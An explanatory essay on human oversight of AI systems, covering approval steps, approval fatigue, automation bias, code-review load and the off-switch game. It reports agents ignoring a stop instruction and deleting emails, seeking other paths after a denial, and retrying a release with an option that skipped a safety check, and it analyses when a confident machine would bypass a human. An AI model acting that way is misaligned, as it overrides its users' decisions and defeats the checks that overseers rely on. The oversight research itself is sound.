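# Steering AI systems through human mediators: what it guarantees and how human error spreads

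## What a human mediator is and where one can stand

A human mediator is a person through whom an AI system's inputs, actions, goals or values must pass. One example is an accountant who approves each payment before a bookkeeping program sends it. Another is a paid rater whose comparisons of chatbot replies shape the chatbot's next version. Organisations use mediators because they expect them to catch the system's mistakes or supply something it lacks, such as knowledge of what its owners want.

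The literature has several names for overlapping ideas. "Human in the loop" usually refers to a person who takes part in a system's operation, and "human oversight" to someone who watches and can step in. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define oversight as one or more people deliberately monitoring a system and intervening when they see a risk. Mediation is wider because it includes people who shape a system before anyone uses it. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, a 2026 paper from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, a government body), Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point out that human judgement enters at every stage of training. People curate the data, express the preferences from which models learn, audit the systems and watch them at work.

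The words "must pass" exclude bystanders. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) observe in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that someone who can only watch will see a risk come true without being able to do anything about it. They also describe the "pseudo-option", such as a stop button that doesn't work. A person given such a button isn't a mediator, even if they look like one on the organisation chart.

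### Mediator, principal, user, developer

The principal is the person or institution whose purposes the system should serve. Economists use the word for anyone who delegates work to an agent, and *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) applies it to AI. Alignment is usually described as AI acting in accordance with human intentions or values. That description leaves open whose values count, but anyone who uses the word "principal" at least has to ask. A user operates the system or receives its results, and a developer builds and trains it. The mediator can be any of these people or someone else.

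Gaube and colleagues give a hospital example in which radiologists and emergency doctors use an AI tool that marks regions of suspected bleeding on head CT scans. A senior radiologist audits the diagnoses, and clinical safety officers watch for a slow decline in the tool's performance, which might lead a developer to retrain it. The principal is less obvious. It could be the hospital, which also wants short queues, or the patient, who mostly wants any bleeding to be found.

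One person often holds several roles. A radiologist who corrects an AI-written report is both user and mediator, and someone who asks a chatbot for a letter and reads it before posting it is principal, user and mediator. The overlap is harmless in the letter example, but it can also do damage. Sterz and colleagues describe a personnel manager who must invite only the best candidates and also correct unfairness in the software's ranking. If the only remedy for the unfairness is to invite people who look less suitable on paper, the two tasks conflict, and the manager may well neglect the oversight.

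### Places to stand

The most familiar place for a human mediator is at the system's inputs and outputs, choosing or reading them. For example, a clinic receptionist might type patients' questions into an AI assistant, leave out their names, and read each answer before passing it on. A mistake here usually spoils only one answer.

A mediator can also stand between a system's choice of an action and the action itself. For example, a purchasing program might fill a basket with office supplies but place no order until the office manager clicks "approve". This lets the manager stop a mistake before it costs anything, but she has to foresee what the order would lead to.

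Further back, people supply the judgements from which a system learns its goals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters repeatedly compare two replies to the same question and pick the better one, and developers train a model to produce replies that such people rate highly. The raters never see the later conversations where the model applies what it learned. One careless choice among thousands hardly matters, but a habitual preference, such as for confident prose, can affect everything the model writes afterwards.

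Some human mediators set the values that raters and approvers apply. For example, a school's governors might decide that an AI homework tutor should offer hints before answers and alert a teacher when a pupil writes about self-harm. The governors don't judge individual outputs, but raters and approvers use their decision as the standard for doing so. If that standard is wrong, people who apply it correctly won't notice anything wrong.

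### How much the human changes

Two mediators at the same point in a system can have very different amounts of influence. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller et al., 2025; presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026) describes this difference using oracle machines, a concept from the theory of computation. An oracle machine is a program that sends questions to an outside source, the "oracle", and continues with whatever answers it receives. In the paper's model, the program contains everything the developers could write down in advance, and the human is the oracle, who supplies what they could not. The model allows for a human who is wrong or inconsistent, and for different people filling the role on different days.

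Chiodo and colleagues call a question to the human a *real query* only if the program can take different paths after the answer and those paths do not all lead to the same set of possible outputs. Being able to press an emergency stop does not make a query real, because stopping produces no output. They distinguish three set-ups by the number of real queries and illustrate them with a route planner for a car.

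| Set-up | Real queries | Route planner | Failures it particularly invites |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trivial monitoring | None; the human can only let the result through or stop it | The program shows one route, and the driver takes it or doesn't | Fatigue, automation bias, lack of courage or authority to stop |
| Endpoint action | Exactly one, at the end, and the answer is the output | The program shows several routes, and the driver picks one | Unclear or incomplete displays, too little time, a biased judgement with no second check |
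| Involved interaction | More than one, with no limit fixed in advance | The driver says "I want to visit my sibling"; questions follow, each depending on the last answer, and the result may be a train journey | Unclear roles, tiredness over a long exchange, biases that pile up |

"Trivial" refers to the computation. The ability to stop a machine can matter enormously, and Chiodo and colleagues call it a crucial safety role. But the monitoring human cannot turn a bad result into a better one.

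The boundaries between the set-ups are less firm than they look in the table. Suppose the route planner asks the driver twenty fixed yes-or-no questions. It could instead present one list at the end, with a route for every combination of answers. The two versions are mathematically similar, but the list would have 2<sup>20</sup> entries, a little over a million, which is too many for a driver to use. A set-up can also move from one row to another without anybody redesigning it. SCHUFA, a credit-scoring company, passed its scores to banks, which decided who got a loan. Formally that was an endpoint action, but the banks relied so heavily on the score that the EU's Court of Justice treated the scoring itself as an automated decision, with consequences under data-protection law.

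Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction. Each real query makes the program put some intermediate step into terms a person can follow, and gives the person a chance to spot trouble or bring in values. This seems right, but the formal part of the argument shows only that a given human and machine can compute more functions together through repeated queries than through a single one. Some of the extra functions are harmful, and nothing in the formalism selects for the good ones. Chiodo and colleagues also concede that the longer the exchange runs, the harder it becomes to say whose contribution caused a failure. Their scheme covers systems in use but leaves out human input during training, so the rater and the school governors fall outside it.

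Chiodo and colleagues sort failures into five kinds. The machine's components can fail, for example through a biased output or an unexpected input. The workflow can fail, for instance by giving the human too little time or power. The interface between the two can fail, through a confusing display or poor training. The human can fail, through fatigue, stress or automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Outside circumstances can also be at fault, such as unreasonable laws or pressure at work. Chiodo and colleagues drew the list mainly from ethics consultations with more than 25 AI start-ups between 2020 and 2022, then compared their findings with the literature. The list is useful as a checklist, but it provides little information about how often each failure happens.

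In the fatal Uber crash of March 2018, an employee sat at the wheel of a self-driving test car to take over if something went wrong. The software first detected a pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collision, misclassified the pedestrian for the next 4.1 seconds, and first warned the driver 0.2 seconds before impact, which is roughly a human reaction time. The driver had been looking down for about six seconds. Criminal and civil liability fell on the driver. But a workflow in which a person waits at the controls with nothing to do, and then has a fifth of a second to react, was going to produce this kind of human error sooner or later.

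Sterz and colleagues approach the same problem by looking at the overseer. They argue that an overseer is effective if and only if they have the power to make a relevant difference, know enough about the situation, are in control of their own actions (including being awake and attentive), and want to do the job properly. A real query guarantees at most the first of these conditions.

### Authorised, matching, good

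Someone who says that a system is under human control may mean that a human authorised its actions, that they match the human's judgement, or that they are good. One of these claims can easily be true while another is false.

At six in the evening, the office manager clicks "approve" on forty orders without opening them. She has authorised all forty, but nobody can tell whether any of them matches her judgement, because she hasn't formed one. The next morning she reads an order for cheap chairs carefully and approves it because she thinks the chairs are sound. This order matches her judgement, but the chairs may still collapse. Conversely, an order that goes through without her approval because of a software fault might be exactly what the office needed.

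The three claims also need different evidence. A log of clicks is enough to show that the mediator authorised an action. To find out whether the action matches her judgement, somebody has to ask what she would conclude with the facts in front of her and time to think. Whether the action is good depends on facts about the world and on a standard for what counts as good. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* research agenda assumes, for its problems about human raters, that outputs have a true quality that someone could in theory know. That assumption is fair for computer code that runs or doesn't, but much less safe for the school governors' choices.

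Much confusion comes from treating evidence for the weakest claim as evidence for the strongest. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) conclude from decades of research on automation that having a person in the process does not ensure good judgment. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of human control, where a person is responsible for preventing harm but has no means to do so.

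### Kinds of error, and what counts as a guarantee

A random error varies from case to case and averages out over many judgements. A teacher who randomly marks some essays a little high and others a little low still gets the class average about right. A systematic error goes in the same direction each time. If the teacher always favours long essays, marking another thousand won't remove the bias and will make it easier to mistake for a fact about the essays. UK AISI lists several sources of systematic error in the training signal raters provide, including idiosyncratic prior beliefs, limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots.

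Whether an error is systematic can depend on what one averages over. One rater's dislike of bullet points is systematic across everything that rater sees, but in a large panel it may cancel against other people's tastes. This is a reason to pool several raters, which UK AISI suggests studying, but pooling does not reduce a blind spot that the whole panel shares.

Correlated errors are mistakes that several mediators, or a mediator and an AI system, tend to make on the same cases. Suppose the office manager misses one fraudulent invoice in ten, and so does an AI checker. If their mistakes have nothing to do with each other, both will miss the same invoice about one time in a hundred. If the same clever forgeries fool both, the figure is one in ten, and the second check has added nothing. Shi and colleagues measure this with the *excess joint error*:

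Pr(human wrong and AI wrong) − Pr(human wrong) × Pr(AI wrong)

For the invoices it is zero in the first case and 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.09 in the second. The two individual error rates don't determine this number, since they are the same in both cases. Overlooking the overlap leads to false confidence. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a case with higher stakes, in which people judge the safety of an AI system from many pieces of research. If they wrongly treat the pieces as independent, they become more confident in the system than the evidence justifies.

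The one-in-a-hundred figure is also a small example of a guarantee, meaning a statement that holds whenever its listed assumptions hold. It follows from the two error rates only if the errors are independent. A result that people have usually observed is not a guarantee, since a checker that caught every forgery last year could still miss a new kind of forgery.

Assessing a guarantee therefore means examining its assumptions. "No order leaves without the manager's approval" guarantees authorisation, and it assumes only that the program cannot bypass the approval step and that nobody else can use the manager's account. "No order leaves that the manager would reject on reading it" also assumes that she reads each order. "No harmful order leaves" further assumes that her judgement is correct. Engineers can inspect the assumptions about software and passwords. Assumptions about what a person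 does on an ordinary working day are much harder to check, but designs often rely on them. Current proposals for supervising very capable systems break a hard question into smaller ones, and *Automated alignment is harder than you think* notes that they assume a single human can judge each small question clearly and correctly. Experts are likely to keep disagreeing on some of those questions.

### Five weak points

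Voudouris and colleagues name five bottlenecks in human supervision, one of which is that people's judgements are biased and shift with context. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop proposal by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, gives examples from psychology. An irrelevant third option can change which of two others a person prefers, and a number seen beforehand pulls later estimates towards it. A rater comparing chatbot replies is open to the same effects.

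Values also differ between people and cultures and change over time, so two careful raters can disagree without either having made a mistake. Averaging their answers yields a compromise that perhaps neither would endorse.

Human mediators also have limited attention and can read only so much in a day, while AI systems produce ever more behaviour to check. UK AISI expects that, by default, nearly everything a human auditor sees will be fine, which makes it hard to stay alert for the rare fault.

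People are also poor at counterfactual reasoning, which means working out what would have happened otherwise. To judge whether approving an order was wise, the office manager has to estimate how a different order would have turned out.

Expertise is the remaining bottleneck, because a mediator may be unable to verify work in a field where the system knows more. UK AISI's example is a model that writes code for human judges who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. Hiring ten such judges instead of one helps less than it seems to, because they all lack the same knowledge and will tend to approve the same faulty code.

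## Approving or stopping single actions

At an approval step, a program must wait for a person's permission before it acts. For example, a purchasing program proposes an order, and an office manager sees a description of it and either clicks "approve" or stops it. If she stops it, the program receives the refusal and tries something else or gives up.

AI agents have made it common for people to approve or stop single actions. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions, such as sending emails or booking flights. Coding agents, which write and run software, may ask a developer for permission to run a command, open a file or install a package. A developer can get dozens of these requests a day.

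An approval step has to be built into the software, because telling an agent to ask first doesn't guarantee that it will. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and carried on when she told it to stop. Her instruction was only text for the model to read. In a proper approval step, separate software receives each request the agent sends to its tools and passes it on only after a person approves it. This works whatever the agent's goals, provided the agent can't bypass it.

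### What the step guarantees

An approval step prevents the actions it covers from running without permission, as long as every such action goes through it and the agent can't change the step's settings. It guarantees only that actions are authorised, so a harmful action can still run if it is approved.

Approval steps don't cover every action, because asking each time would be unbearable. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, lets the model read and search files without asking. Users then exempt more actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026 nearly half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run automatically, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. The guarantee still holds in those sessions, but it applies to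 almost no actions.

The description can also leave out what matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but, if approved, permits whatever code the file contains. User review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports the paper examined. In 31 of them the prompt gave the user too little information, and in 80 the user had set the agent to run without prompts (some reports involve both). Some products show even less. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes prompts that read "Allow this action?" with no context, which leave the user more or less guessing. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that the effects of an agent's actions may never appear in the code it delivers, so checking the finished work may not help either.

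Refusing one action leaves the agent free to try others, and *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) notes that agents are designed to look for another path after a user denies a request. If that path uses an action that the approval step doesn't cover, the harm happens anyway, even though the guarantee still holds. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that tried to release software, failed a safety check, and tried again with an option that skipped the check.

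Finally, the mediator can look at a harmful action and approve it. How often this happens depends on how well she judges and how many harmless actions she also has to judge.

### Ten harmful actions in ten thousand

Suppose the purchasing program proposes 10,000 actions in a year and 10 of them are harmful, such as a payment to a fraudster. The manager does well enough to satisfy most employers. She catches 90% of the harmful actions, so her miss rate (the share of harmful actions she lets through) is 10%. She also stops 5% of the harmless ones, which is her false alarm rate.

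| | Stopped | Allowed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless | about 500 | about 9,490 | 9,990 |

Only 9 of her roughly 509 stops are justified, which is under 2%. In general, if *p* is the share of proposed actions that are harmful, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false alarm rate, then

justified share of stops = *p*(1 − *m*) / [*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*]

When *p* is tiny, false alarms far outnumber justified stops unless *f* is tiny too. For half of the manager's stops to be justified, she could wrongly stop only nine of the 9,990 harmless actions, a rate of 0.09%, and few people judge anything that precisely.

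Reading the year's 10,000 requests at ten seconds each takes her about 28 hours, and about one in a thousand is harmful. Nearly all her stops are pointless. She hears about those promptly, because a colleague is waiting for something routine such as toner, but she may never hear about a harmful action she let through, so she becomes less strict. If her false alarm rate falls to 1% and she catches only half of the harmful actions, she makes about 100 pointless stops instead of 500, and the justified share of her stops rises to nearly 5%. Everybody in the office thinks the process has improved, but five harmful actions now get through instead of one.

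The usual name for this is approval fatigue: after enough requests, people stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

### How people answer permission requests

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August 2026 figures; an earlier Anthropic figure was 93%. Such high rates don't prove that users are rubber-stamping, since a perfect manager in the office example would approve 99.9% of requests. Anthropic acknowledges that most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but still takes the figure as a sign that many users approve by reflex.

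Testing whether people read permission prompts requires inserting a request they should refuse. Anthropic did this with 1,053 professional testers, whom a research vendor recruited and paid. The testers knew they were in a study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the response. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. An automatic classifier, a model that sorts actions into safe and risky, blocked 89% of the same commands.

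This result calls for some caution. The testers worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they had nothing of their own to lose. Anthropic published the figures in the announcement that made the classifier the default, so it had an interest in how the comparison came out. The comparison also counts only catches, so a checker that blocked everything would score 100%. But these objections would have to explain much of the 86% miss rate before the result became reassuring.

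The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue, but part of the drop could be a difference between people, since those who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. The early figure is more worrying, because people who had seen few prompts still let through about five in six dangerous commands. Tiredness therefore can't be the main explanation.

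Yan's experiment is smaller but measures both kinds of error. Participants from outside the software industry each supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, involving emails, a trip to the airport and some purchases. Eleven actions were necessary for the day's tasks. The other seven were "overreach", meaning they went beyond anything the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. In the group of 34 who had to approve every action, participants blocked 59.6% of the overreach (a miss rate of about 40%) and allowed 94.1% of the necessary actions (a false alarm rate of about 6%). They spent 142 seconds on all 18 decisions, or about eight seconds per action.

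However, an action can overreach without doing harm. In this group, 88% allowed the assistant to phone the airport to confirm the flight, which many people would be glad of, but only 21% allowed it to post publicly that they were travelling. So some of the "misses" were probably cases where people saw the proposed action and liked it. That explanation is less plausible for the 35% who let the assistant read private messages that no task required.

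Approvals can also mislead if the system or its developer treats them as a record of what the user wants. *Let the Agent Do It?* argues that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to get on with the task. Someone who has clicked "allow" forty times hasn't necessarily agreed to a forty-first action of the same kind. Users' sense of control is just as unreliable. Yan's participants reported high control under all three permission designs in the experiment, including the one in which they blocked the least.

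### When the mediator has seen the AI's answer

At an approval step, the mediator always sees the AI system's answer before forming her own, because the proposed action is itself a recommendation. This encourages automation bias and anchoring. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite evidence that people agree with an AI system's decision more often if they see it before making up their own minds.

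The problem predates today's agents. Gaube and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues as part of the evidence that overseers can fail to notice bad outputs or to intervene effectively. The largest recent study, by Shi and colleagues in October 2026, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 paid raters on 3,957 items. The items came from eight datasets and covered tasks that resemble oversight, such as deciding whether an agent's plan is unsafe or whether a model is lying. The researchers looked for tasks that models often get wrong, so the accuracy figures are lower than they would be on everyday questions. At least three people rated each item in each condition, and the most common answer counted as the human answer.

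Without help, people were right on 62.5% of the items, and Claude Sonnet, one of the two models in the study, was right on 65.3%. On 12.7% of the items, people were right and Sonnet was wrong, so someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right on 78.0%.

Other raters had one of two kinds of AI help. In one, Sonnet supplied up to three candidate answers, each with a short rationale. The interface showed them in random order and hid the model's confidence to discourage raters from following the leading answer. In the other, Google's Gemini split the task into smaller questions and drafted answers to the ones it was confident about. The rater could edit these drafts.

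| Kind of help | Right overall | Right where the model was wrong | Change where the model was right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Candidate answers (Sonnet) | 62.5% → 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% | +7.3 points |
| Smaller questions (Gemini) | 62.5% → 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% | +11.5 points |

The overall drop of 0.8 points conceals two larger, opposite changes. With Sonnet's help, people gained 7.3 points on the 65.3% of items that Sonnet got right, which adds about 4.8 points to their total. They lost 16.1 points on the other 34.7%, which subtracts about 5.6. A human mediator who checks an AI system is useful mainly in the cases the system gets wrong, and in those cases the share of correct human answers fell by almost half.

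Excess joint error, the measure of shared mistakes from the previous section, also increases. For Sonnet, it works out to about 9 percentage points when people judge alone and about 14 when they have its help. An organisation that counts the human as an independent second check would therefore be more wrong when the human is assisted than when the human judges alone.

One of the datasets comes close to an approval step, because raters had to say whether an agent's detailed plan was safe. Raters working alone recognised 89.7% of the unsafe plans, compared with 81.2% when they were given candidate answers and 84.9% when they were given smaller questions. With help, they raised fewer false alarms about safe plans but missed more unsafe ones.

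Shi and colleagues describe these as observational comparisons and don't claim that the help caused the change. Differences between the groups of raters could account for part of it. The analysis also compares raters with the model's standalone answers, which weren't always the advice the raters saw. But some details suggest how help could do harm. When Sonnet's top candidate was wrong but another on the list was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on the lie-detection dataset and 16% on a dataset about emotional conversations. They couldn't see the ranking, so they can't have been deferring to the top answer. Perhaps the wrong answer came with a more convincing rationale. With Gemini, on a dataset of cultural knowledge, the system had already filled in 96% of the smaller questions, so a method meant to bring in human knowledge mostly had people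 checking the system's answers.

### Code review at double the load

Most software companies had an approval step long before they had AI agents. A developer submits a pull request, a proposed code change that colleagues can read, comment on and approve before it becomes part of the product. AI tools let developers write far more pull requests, but reviewers still read at the same speed.

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of completed pull requests per engineer. The company reached this goal after ten months, by which time it labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI. The total number of pull requests had grown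 to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review.

The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a substantive review, meaning one that included a comment in a human's own words, fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Silent approvals, where someone approves without writing anything, stayed at about half of all pull requests.

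The median reviewer wrote about three reviews with comments per month both before and after the change, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have done a fairly fixed amount of careful reading and approved the extra work without it, rather than becoming careless. Some silent approvals may still have followed a careful look, but there is no way to tell from the records. Pull requests labelled as AI-written drew about 9% more human comments than comparable ones by the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to completion. So reviewers weren't approving code without scrutiny just because AI wrote it.

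As review became thinner, the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change, a rough sign of faulty code, declined slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems reasonable. But a reversal happens only if somebody notices a fault and decides to undo the change, and the researchers had no data on outages or on how hard the code will be to maintain. The study also covers a single firm that was unusually keen on AI, and it can't separate the effect of AI from everything else that changed there.

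The case does show how pressure on mediators leads to gaps in coverage. Late in the period, the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval, so no human had to look at them. Claude Code users who switch off their approval prompts do the same on a smaller scale.

### Fewer requests

If too many requests wear people out, one remedy is to send fewer by letting users set standing rules in advance. Yan asked a second group of participants to choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. This cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but the group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who had to approve everything.

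The rules themselves caused little of the damage, because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most of the overreach back to them. They then approved 67% of the overreach they saw, against 40% in the group without rules. It isn't clear why they were so much more lenient. Some of the difference may come from who was in the group, since Yan assigned participants at random at first but later recruited extra people for this condition alone. The result doesn't support the idea that people with fewer prompts judge each one more carefully.

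Another way to cut requests is to have a model screen the actions first. In Yan's third group, a model let 8 of the 18 actions run and sent the other 10 to the user, including all seven cases of overreach. Participants blocked 53.9% of the overreach, slightly less than those who saw every action, and all the overreach that ran did so because a participant approved it.

Anthropic has gone further and taken the human out of most decisions. In August 2026 it made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans. In this mode, a classifier checks the riskier actions and blocks those it flags. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the human takes over again. In an early test by Anthropic, the classifier wrongly flagged 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's staff and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what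 the user wanted. In the office example, these rates would mean about 40 pointless stops a year instead of 500, with roughly 8 of the 10 harmful actions caught. About 17% of the stops would be justified. However, a miss rate from only 52 cases is rough, and the two rates come from different sets of actions.

In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said earlier as consent. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (pull request) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. A human in the classifier's place could make the same mistake, because people also misread their colleagues' instructions.

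There is also some evidence from ordinary use. Among sessions that its safety monitoring had flagged, Anthropic found that 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for. However, a model graded the sessions, and users may choose manual approval for riskier work. With a classifier screening actions, the guarantee also changes: no covered action runs without permission from either a person or a model. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

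### Better-placed requests

Approval requests can also be better timed or more informative. One proposal is to ask for approval of a whole plan instead of each step. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of individual permission requests, so they clearly engage more with plans. But many of those rejections may be about taste, such as preferring a different design, and the figures don't measure how many dangerous plans people catch. An agent may also depart from its plan. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to its later actions.

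Another proposal is batch review, where the agent finishes a logical unit of work and then shows all the changes together. This lets the mediator judge related actions side by side, but it suits only actions she can still undo. Where to put such checks in a long task depends on how errors build up from one step to the next.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence on which cases deserve attention. In four workshops, experts in psychology and computer science checked an AI system's grading of student tests. Each participant had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the AI's typical mistakes or concentrating on borderline grades. The workshops recorded how participants felt about the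 work but didn't test which approach finds the most errors.

*Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that approval prompts should show whether the user could undo the action. Together with a plain statement of what the command would change, this would address the "python3 setup.py" problem. But Yan's prompts already described each action in plain language, including the recipient or the amount of money, and people who saw every prompt still allowed 40% of the overreach.

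### Judging first

If people lean towards an answer they have already seen, they could record their own judgement first. The office manager might note which supplier she would use and roughly what she would pay before the program shows her its order. Mitchell and colleagues call this a pre-commitment mechanism and point out that it also leaves a record for later audits.

The evidence for it is indirect. Shi and colleagues propose it as one way to preserve the human corrections that were lost in their study, but they didn't test it. Their paper and the one by Mitchell and colleagues both rely on a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues of "cognitive forcing", which means making people think about a problem before they can accept a machine's answer. Mitchell and colleagues also read that study as early evidence that users may dislike systems designed to reduce their reliance on AI. A gentler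 version is to show people evidence without the model's conclusion. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Jain and colleagues in which raters who were given search results and evidence in this way relied on AI more appropriately.

Judging first also takes time. Nobody will write down a prediction for each of 10,000 purchases, so this remedy makes sense only once something else has narrowed the requests to a few that matter.

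### Rotation, breaks and planted errors

Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, shifts, and rotation, in which people move between tasks or between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. The last of these is also meant to prevent loss of skill. They draw on earlier research but report no trial with people who approve an agent's actions. The best available hint of how much rotation could help is that Anthropic's testers went from refusing about 17% of dangerous commands to refusing about 5%. If tiredness caused all of that decline and a change of task restored people completely, rotation would bring them back to 17%. That would be a worthwhile improvement, but mediators would still miss 83% of dangerous commands, too many to be much of a safeguard.

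An organisation can plant known faults among the real requests to see whether the mediator catches them, as Anthropic did once with each tester. This measures the miss rate directly, which approval rates can't do, and Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed fault could trigger a break or retraining. Planting faults should also make the job less hopeless. If the office manager's employer adds 90 fake frauds to her 10,000 requests and she catches 90% of these too, about 15% of her stops will be correct instead of under 2%. Whether this would keep her attentive for a whole year is untested.

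Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the records to evaluate staff. If a mediator knows that her pay depends on the planted errors, she has good reason to learn what they look like and much less reason to worry about frauds that don't resemble them.

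## When a system has reason to defer to a fallible human

An approval step restrains an agent whatever its goals, as long as the agent can't bypass it. Researchers have also asked when an agent that could bypass it would still have reason to let a human decide, a choice they call deference. They worry that an agent with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it couldn't achieve the goal afterwards. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee, which can't do so if it has been switched off.

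### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduced the problem to a single decision. A machine could take one action, such as placing an order, which has some value *U* to a human. The human knows *U*. The machine knows only how likely each possible value is, and its goal is to get her as much value as it can. It moves first and has three options:

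- It can act without asking, which yields *U*.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. She then allows it, which yields *U*, or switches the machine off, which yields 0.

If *a*(*U*) is the chance that she allows an action of value *U*, the machine's incentive to wait is

E[*a*(*U*)*U*] − max(E[*U*], 0)

where E stands for the average over all the values the machine considers possible. The first term is what the machine can expect if she decides. The second is the best it can do alone, which is to act if the action is good on average and switch itself off otherwise.

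A rational human in this model allows the action when *U* is positive and stops it when *U* is negative. If the machine waits for her decision, it gets all the good outcomes and none of the bad ones, whereas if it decides alone, it must accept both or neither. The incentive to wait is therefore never negative, and it is positive whenever the action could turn out either way, even if the machine is nearly sure the action is good.

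The argument holds only if her decision is related to *U*. If lightning, rather than the human, sometimes triggered the switch, waiting would yield a fixed fraction of E[*U*], which can't beat the better of acting and switching off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the incentive to defer also disappears if designers model the human as a random part of the environment.

The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The human knows what the action is worth to her and chooses accordingly. The machine's only goal is her benefit, asking her carries no penalty, and her decision is the only further evidence the machine can get. Most later work drops one or more of these assumptions.

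### How good the human has to be

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability *p*, which is at least one half, and −10 otherwise. The human gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. If the machine acts without asking, it can expect

10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 10(2*p* − 1)

If it waits, it gains 10 when the action is good and she allows it, and loses 10 when the action is bad and she allows it anyway:

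10*p*(1 − *e*) − 10(1 − *p*)*e* = 10(*p* − *e*)

The system errs with probability 1 − *p* if it acts alone, and the human errs with probability *e*, so waiting for the human is better only when *e* is below 1 − *p*.

| Machine's confidence (*p*) | Acting | Waiting, human errs 2% of the time | Waiting, human errs 10% of the time | Break-even error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0 | 4.8 | 4.0 | 50% |
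| 80% | 6.0 | 7.8 | 7.0 | 20% |
| 95% | 9.0 | 9.3 | 8.5 | 5% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.7 | 8.9 | 1% |

At 95% confidence, the machine should wait for a human who errs 2% of the time but not for one who errs 10% of the time. At 99%, it shouldn't wait for either. As the machine becomes more confident, the human must be more accurate to be worth waiting for, and the possible gain from waiting shrinks. Even a perfect human adds only 10(1 − *p*) points, where *p* is the machine's confidence. That is half a point at 95% confidence and a tenth of a point at 99%.

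Here *p* is the machine's own estimate, and it can be wrong. Suppose a machine is 95% confident that an action will turn out well, but such actions do so only 80% of the time. If the human errs 10% of the time, the machine acts without waiting for them, because it expects 9 points from acting and 8.5 from waiting. Acting actually gets it 6 points on average, and waiting would have got it 7. An overconfident system therefore bypasses people who could have corrected it.

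People also rarely make both kinds of mistake equally often. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, worked out the general case and found that the machine's best choice depends on only five numbers. These are the probability *p* of a good action, the average gain *G* from a good action, the average loss *L* from a bad one, and the human's miss rate *m* and false alarm rate *f*. It follows from their expected values that a machine that would otherwise act should wait if

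(1 − *p*)(1 − *m*)*L* > *p f G*

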